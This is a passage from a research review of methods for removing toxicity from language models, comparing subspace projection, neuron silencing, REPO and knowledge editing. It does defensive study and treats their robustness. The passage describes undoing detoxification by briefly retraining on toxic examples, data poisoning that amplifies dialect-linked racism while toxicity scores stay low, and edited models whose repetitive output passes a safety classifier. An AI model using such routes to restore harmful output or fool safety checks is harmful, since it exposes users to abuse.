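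GLOSS started editing at an earlier layer than ProFS in four of the six models. In the other two, Llama and Gemma, GLOSS did better than ProFS by 0.051 and 0.003. The Gemma difference is smaller than the variation that Uppaal and colleagues saw between samples of pairs in GPT-2.

GLOSS also differs from ProFS in sharing its directions across layers and filtering them by the bad-word list. Duan and colleagues ran a version without the filter, so the effects of these two differences can be separated.

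| Model | ProFS: per layer, no filter | Shared, no filter | GLOSS: shared, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.317 | 0.298 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.227 | 0.248 | 0.214 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.374 | 0.304 | 0.283 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.245 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.231 | 0.267 | 0.228 |

Without the filter, the shared subspace did worse than ProFS in four of the six models. Much of GLOSS's advantage therefore seems to come from discarding directions unrelated to toxicity, and one could do that within each layer too. Adding the same filter to ProFS would test this, but the published comparisons don't include that version.

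The layer experiments give some evidence for the shared subspace. In GPT-2, removing the directions that ProFS had estimated in early layers made the model more toxic. In the Qwen3 models, removing the shared directions from early layers lowered toxicity but severely worsened perplexity. We would expect both results if early layers write in the shared directions but estimates made from those layers are poor. The two results come from different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

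Pooling layers hasn't removed the need for data either. One objection to ProFS was that its estimates are noisy when it has few pairs. Yet with 50 pairs, GLOSS lowered toxicity in Qwen3-8B by only 5%, to 0.428, while ProFS lowered it in GPT-2 by 36%. GLOSS lowered toxicity to 0.326 with 200 pairs and 0.253 with 500, but adding more pairs made almost no further difference.

### Editing the stream just before the output

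ProFS and GLOSS change only the output of feed-forward layers. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* replaces the final stream h with h − βPh, which also affects what attention heads and unedited layers have added. To find the toxic tokens that determine P, the researchers had the model continue 2,000 prompts and deleted the words of each continuation one at a time. They counted a token as toxic if deleting it lowered the score of the whole continuation by at least 0.5.

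They compared this with ProFS, using the edited models that Uppaal's team released, and then applied both edits together. The table gives toxicity on the challenge prompts, with perplexity in brackets.

| Model | Unedited | ProFS | Final stream | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.504 (7.7) | 0.348 (8.9) | 0.314 (9.2) | 0.297 (9.2) |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 0.393 (9.0) | 0.287 (10.5) | 0.259 (12.2) | 0.262 (10.8) |
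| GPT-J-6B | 0.509 (13.4) | 0.423 (16.0) | 0.362 (15.3) | 0.340 (17.5) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.543 (30.0) | 0.245 (33.5) | 0.539 (30.2) | 0.246 (34.2) |

ProFS works well in GPT-2, where it removed 55% of the toxicity, but it removed only 31% in Mistral and 17% in GPT-J. The GPT-2 result may therefore overstate how well ProFS works in other models. Duan and colleagues also measured a 17% reduction in GPT-J.

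In the three larger models, adding the final-stream edit to ProFS lowered toxicity more than ProFS alone did, so ProFS had evidently left toxic content in the stream. Some of it may have come from attention heads or from layers that ProFS didn't edit, and some may lie in directions that ProFS missed.

The final-stream edit had no effect on GPT-2 Medium. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* attributes this to the limited capacity of small models, but the number of directions offers a simpler explanation. The experiments used 1,024 directions in every model, and GPT-2 Medium's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. If the directions span the whole space, P is the identity matrix. With β = 0.1, the value used for this model, the edit then replaces h with 0.9h, which doesn't change how the model ranks possible next tokens. The number of directions may also explain why EigenShift, which scales down directions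 in the output matrix, had no effect on GPT-2 Medium in the paper's tests.

In Mistral, the edit halves the residual stream's component along 1,024 directions, a quarter of the total. GLOSS removed only 8 from Qwen3-8B, a model of the same width, so this is hardly a narrow toxic subspace. The published results include no control with 1,024 random directions, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on choosing toxic ones. Average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension stayed at about 70%.

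The experimenters also trained a classifier to predict from the final stream whether the next token would be toxic, and applied the edit only when the classifier predicted toxicity. Compared with applying the edit to every token, this lowered Mistral's toxicity from 0.314 to 0.286 and its perplexity from 9.2 to 8.6. Most tokens are harmless, so an edit that skips them can be more aggressive on the rest.

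*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) approaches detoxification with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where most of the numbers aᵢ are zero for any given token. Training needs no toxicity labels, and a researcher can look through the dictionary afterwards for vectors that are active on abuse. This should give cleaner units than neurons, each of which often serves several purposes. But the stream is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Setting one aᵢ to zero is a form of ablation, and other dictionary vectors that overlap with the deleted one can still contribute to the same direction. The reconstruction argument therefore applies to the dictionary as much as to the value vectors, unless the edit also projects out the direction.

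### Deleting neurons or projecting out a subspace

None of these experiments compares deleting neurons with projecting out a subspace in the same model, with equal damage to the model, which would be the most important test of the reconstruction argument. Duan and colleagues silenced neurons in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B, but the published GLOSS results are for six other models, all much larger.

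Results on GPT-2 Medium can be roughly compared across papers because the prompts and scorer were the same. Silencing 500 neurons removed about 15% of the toxicity, while ProFS, a projection method, removed 44% in one study and 55% in another. But ProFS also raised perplexity by 9% to 11%, and the plots for the silenced neurons don't show perplexity. If silencing 500 neurons barely raised perplexity, a fair test would silence more neurons until perplexity rose as much as it did with ProFS.

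Removing a subspace may not always work better than removing neurons, and in Mistral-7B it may work worse. When Suau and colleagues zeroed their expert units, toxicity on toxic prompts fell by 54% and perplexity rose by about 0.5. ProFS cut toxicity by 31% and raised perplexity by 1.2. These results aren't directly comparable, because the two studies measured toxicity differently and the zeroing was itself partly a projection.

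Projection is also not clearly the best way to use a toxic direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues halved toxicity with 1% shifts to neuron activations, and perplexity barely rose. GLOSS cut toxicity by 43% in the same model and raised perplexity by 15%. The small shifts push the stream away from slurs, while projection can only stop the edited layers from pushing it towards them.

Simpler safeguards do about as well on the challenge prompts. One method that Duan and colleagues tested has the model rate the toxicity of its own output, rewrite it up to three times if the rating is too high, and refuse to answer if that fails. In Qwen3-8B this gave a toxicity score of 0.243, against 0.253 for GLOSS, and did not change perplexity. GLOSS did better in the other five models, though by only 0.003 in Llama. Self-checking takes extra computation and sometimes produces no answer. It also leaves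 the toxic content in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the check gets the original behaviour.

Some of the toxicity that survives projection may come from attention heads. Uppaal and colleagues tested Leong's method, which changes only the outputs of attention heads, on the same GPT-2 model as ProFS. Toxicity was 0.279 with Leong's method and 0.268 with ProFS, and the output was about equally fluent. Editing either the attention heads or the value vectors therefore removes a little under half of the toxicity in this model, but it is unclear whether the two reductions overlap. Uppaal and colleagues leave attention to future work, but extending the projection to it would be straightforward. Multiplying each head's output matrix by I − P, as ProFS does with the value vectors, would also prevent the heads from writing in the toxic subspace.

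## Tests with further training, new prompts and indirect toxicity

ProFS and GLOSS remove between a sixth and a little over half of the toxicity on the challenge prompts, but a lower score doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to write toxic text. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of a slur at some point in a sentence from 30% to 3%. The toxicity score will fall almost as far as if the slur had become impossible. But adding about 2.6 to the slur's token score brings the probability back to 30%, and a little further training or a different prompt may do that. Researchers therefore use more demanding tests, in which they briefly retrain the edited model, change the type or language of the prompts, or look for hostility without swear words.

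### Retraining on ten toxic examples

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) ran the retraining test on a new method, REPO, and four older ones. Like DPO, REPO uses Lee and colleagues' pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. DPO changes how likely the model is to write each text, whereas REPO trains the model to have similar internal states on both.

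To do this, the researchers attach a small network, the discriminator, to the output of the last layer. For every token, it guesses whether the text is toxic. The discriminator learns to guess well, while the language model learns to make it fail by minimising

L = α L_retain − (1 − α) L_disc

Here L_retain measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on non-toxic text differ from the original model's, L_disc is the discriminator's loss, and α sets the balance between them. If the discriminator cannot tell toxic tokens from non-toxic ones, its loss is log 2. The L_retain term stops the model from giving every text the same internal state to reach that value.

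The two continuations share a prompt, so the model's states are identical until the texts diverge. REPO therefore mainly changes what the model does once toxic text has begun. If the model's final state after an insult matches its final state after a polite phrase, it should continue the text the same way in both cases, as it would after the polite phrase.

The researchers trained GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B with each method, then retrained the models for three passes over ten toxic examples. They averaged the results over three random sets of ten. The table shows toxicity on the challenge prompts, measured with Perspective. NPO is related to DPO but focuses on making the rejected texts less likely. RMU pushes the model's internal states on toxic text towards a random direction, and circuit breakers disrupt the states that lead to harmful text.

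| Method | GPT-2: before retraining | GPT-2: after | Gemma: before retraining | Gemma: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

The original models scored 0.513 (GPT-2) and 0.486 (Gemma). Retraining on ten examples therefore undid less of REPO's toxicity reduction (29% in GPT-2 and 15% in Gemma) than of DPO's (46% and 25%).

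Some of the rise may come from new learning. With circuit breakers, GPT-2 ended up more toxic than the original model, so the ten examples must have done more than restore what the method had suppressed. Retraining the original model on the same examples would show how much toxicity they add by themselves, but the published table doesn't include this control. Retraining on at least 100 harmless examples raised toxicity by no more than 0.015, except with DPO in Gemma. There it rose by 0.060, as much as after the ten toxic examples.

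REPO's advantage may partly come from changing the weights more than DPO does. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues cite earlier evidence that methods that change the weights more are better at resisting relearning. They trained REPO with five times DPO's learning rate in both models. That can't be the whole explanation, because in GPT-2 they used the same rate for RMU as for REPO and a rate ten times higher for circuit breakers, and both did worse than REPO.

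It is also unclear how thoroughly REPO erases toxicity from the model's internal states. In GPT-2 Small, REPO lowered toxicity from 0.512 to 0.191 with a two-layer discriminator, but only to 0.240 with a linear one. We would expect this if linear erasure leaves information that a non-linear classifier can detect. The direct test would be to train a new classifier on the finished model, but the researchers don't report doing this.

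In another test, they averaged the difference between the original and edited models' states in each layer, then removed that direction from the edited model's states as it ran. In GPT-2 this raised REPO's toxicity from 0.206 to 0.308, close to DPO's 0.315, so about a third of REPO's benefit in that model depended on one direction per layer. In Gemma it had almost no effect. REPO also resisted hostile prompts tailored to the edited models better than the other methods did.

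The published robustness results don't cover silenced neurons, ProFS or GLOSS. We therefore don't know whether the effects of projecting out a subspace last longer under retraining than those of DPO, although that expectation is part of the case for removing toxic content from the weights.

### Which neurons REPO changes

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also measured how much training changed each neuron's activation on toxic text. They compared the 2,000 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe, the 2,000 pointing most directly away from it, and 2,000 random others. With REPO, DPO and NPO, the most aligned and most anti-aligned neurons changed most, and neutral ones hardly changed. REPO changed the most aligned neurons considerably more than DPO or NPO did.

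The U-shape can be compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that a neuron's alignment was almost uncorrelated with the change in its activation under DPO. Their measure counts rises and falls in activation as opposite changes, while the U-shape concerns only the size of the change. If both ends of the alignment range mix large rises with large falls, the correlation can still be close to zero.

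The U-shape also does not show that toxicity is concentrated in a few neurons, because the weakly aligned neurons are far more numerous and could still contribute more in total. Strongly aligned neurons are probably also more active on toxic text to begin with, in which case almost any change to the residual stream would affect them more. Copying only the strongly aligned neurons' new activations into the original model, as Yang and colleagues did for DPO, would show how much of REPO's benefit these neurons account for.

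The anti-aligned end of the U supports the earlier point that a search for toxic vectors alone misses neurons that matter. REPO also barely changes the toxic vectors. Among the 2,000 most aligned neurons, the keys and value vectors after training had cosine similarities very close to 1 with the originals, so REPO's greater durability doesn't come from deleting them. The researchers attribute it to small weight changes that together produce a much larger change in the activations.

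### Relearning and recombination

Retraining can restore a lost ability by changing the model's weights. The reconstruction argument is that the remaining vectors can produce toxic content after the edit without further weight changes. Evidence that a model relearned toxicity through retraining is easy to mistake for evidence that the remaining vectors can do this.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied relearning with place names instead of toxicity. They trained small models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text, and ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words. They then set the weights of the top-ranked half to zero and retrained the models on the same task. The table shows F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that were correct, and includes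 a run that removed random neurons for comparison.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons | DistilGPT2, location neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Eight epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining, and the concept of location names partly moved to other parts of the model. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to location names, but after retraining an earlier layer did. One neuron that had responded to "1970" and "Bronze" later responded to "Bronze", "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons that already represent something similar are primed to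 take over the lost concept, but say the exact relationship is unclear.

The scores before retraining bear more directly on recombination. DistilBERT's remaining neurons could not do the task without retraining, though removing half the network is far more drastic than removing 500 toxic neurons. DistilGPT2 kept 89% of its F1 without retraining, but this is probably weak evidence that the remaining neurons could make up for the ones removed. Removing random neurons did much more damage, so the ranking had probably missed the neurons DistilGPT2 most needed for the task.

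The retraining data also contained thousands of labeled place names, so the models learned the concept from direct examples. The equivalent for toxicity is retraining on toxic text. In the REPO experiments, retraining on harmless text usually restored much less toxicity than retraining on toxic text did.

Later work found that a lost function can return to its original components instead of moving to new ones. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers corrupted a model's ability to complete comparisons between numbers, then retrained it for three epochs on the original data. The same attention heads and feed-forward layer regained their old roles. This fits the results of Lo and colleagues if a function returns to its old components when they are available and moves elsewhere when they are gone.

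Retraining can also undo a projection. If g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the residual stream, one step of plain gradient descent changes neuron i's value vector by

Δvᵢ = −η mᵢ g

where η is the learning rate and mᵢ the neuron's activation. If g has a component along the deleted direction t, the value vector acquires one too. Projection guarantees that no prompt can make an edited layer write along t, but only while its weights stay fixed. A developer could repeat the projection after every training step, but someone who downloads the model and wants toxic output back would have no reason to.

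### Edits that fail in combination or in other languages

Other edits have failed without any retraining. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that update a model's weights using one example at a time. DINM compares the model's internal states on safe and unsafe text to decide which weights to change, while FT-M fine-tunes the model without searching for toxic locations. The edits were meant to stop six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from complying with harmful requests. Neither method deletes neurons or projects out a subspace, so the failures don't necessarily apply to ProFS or GLOSS.

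Some edits that appeared to work had broken the model. After a strong DINM edit, unsafe answers to 50 test requests almost disappeared, but Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing except repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier labels as safe. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification. Only Qwen2-7B avoided it under DINM, and it too repeated itself after FT-M edits. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers.

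Edits also interfered with one another. The researchers applied ten DINM edits in sequence, each aimed at a different unsafe request, and retested the model on all ten requests after every edit. Failures, meaning unsafe or repetitive answers, fell steadily only in Llama 2. Three models became much more repetitive, and later edits brought back unsafe answers in Ministral. Qwen2 got worse after the eighth edit.

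A test of DINM in other languages used 100 harmful requests translated from English into eight languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Bengali and Thai. DINM worked consistently only in Qwen2. In the other models its effect weakened substantially, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made Ministral less safe. In most models, an edit made in English also did little to make answers to requests in other languages safer.

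Two annotators checked Qwen2's answers in English and Chinese. Before editing, they judged 88 of 100 answers unsafe in English and 90 in Chinese.

| Method | Language of edit | Language of test | Unsafe answers after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | English | English | 3 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 3 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 2 |
| FT-M | English | English | 29 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 82 |
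| FT-M | English | Chinese | 41 |

The DINM edit transferred from English to Chinese without loss, so edits don't always fail in a new language. Oddly, the English FT-M edit worked better on Chinese requests than the Chinese one did. Repetition may explain some of this, since the table counts only unsafe answers and a string of repeated words isn't unsafe.

Repetition may also make the subspace edits look more effective than they are. Duan and colleagues report a fluency score based on the variety of two- and three-word sequences, which falls when a model repeats itself. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 5.44 to 4.24 with ProFS and to 5.17 with GLOSS. GLOSS seems to cause less repetition than ProFS, but neither toxicity figure excludes repetitive outputs. Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS only on English prompts, so whether it works in other languages is also an open question.

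### What automatic scores miss

Duan and colleagues score only the first ten tokens, which favours detecting swear words over implied insults. A slur may take one or two tokens, while an implied insult often needs a whole sentence. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, give the example of a claim that the vast majority of a group are poor because they don't value education. The first ten tokens barely reach "because they don't", so the insult is still incomplete.

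GLOSS also uses a list of bad words to choose its directions and Detoxify, which is sensitive to profanity, to score the result. An edit that replaced every slur with polite contempt would do well on this test. Word lists can also flag harmless text. Surana and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks "kill" also blocks talk of killing cancer cells. Duan and colleagues note that an indicator of implicit bias could replace the word list in GLOSS, but they didn't test one.

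*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) shows that text with a low toxicity score can still be plainly racist. The researchers added a small amount of harmful data to the training of Llama models and gave them prompts in African American Vernacular English. Even where Detoxify scores stayed low, an audit with GPT-4o found stereotypes such as "Unintelligent or lazy" and "Thug" in the answers. However, the auditor was itself a language model, and the experiment made models worse instead of detoxifying them.

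There is little direct evidence on whether detoxification reduces implied insults as much as obscenity. Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, which leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts each next-token probability with the help of two other models:

P ∝ P_base × (P_expert / P_anti)^α

The expert was trained on non-toxic comments and the anti-expert on toxic ones. With this adjustment, none of GPT-2 Small's continuations of the tested RealToxicityPrompts scored above 0.5 on Perspective, but 1.5% of its continuations of ToxiGen prompts did. ToxiGen prompts avoid slurs and rely on stereotypes. The gap is small, and the ToxiGen continuations were 30 tokens long instead of 20, which gave the model more chance to write something toxic. The real failure rate could also be higher, because Perspective may miss polite stereotypes.

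In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) intervened during training instead. They estimated how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output, and penalised the model for predicting the worst 2% of tokens. They report that this reduced both explicit and implicit toxicity, by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training. So explicit and implicit toxicity can fall together, at least when the method doesn't depend on a list of swear words.

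Wang and colleagues' work on attention-head steering provides the closest evidence on internal edits. They used prompts based on ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, which contain mostly indirect hostility, and prompts from ParaDetox, which are more openly offensive. The table shows how much steering reduced the Detoxify score.

| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −27% | −28% | −23% |
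| Vicuna-7B | −22% | −32% | −10% |
| Mistral-7B | −24% | −18% | −20% |
| Qwen-7B | −40% | −49% | −16% |

The reductions were mostly larger for indirect hostility than for open abuse. But Wang and colleagues derived the steering directions for each set from examples in that same set, so the results don't show that an edit aimed at swearing also reduces stereotypes. Detoxify may also have detected mainly the openly abusive parts of the answers.

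Human raters saw a similar improvement in Llama-3-8B, where the average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184. But they rated only 60 outputs per version, so the difference amounts to about three outputs. The published ratings also don't separate indirect hostility from open abuse. Wang and colleagues warn that implicit biases may persist after their edit. Duan and colleagues report no human ratings for GLOSS and no test on prompts designed to draw out stereotypes.
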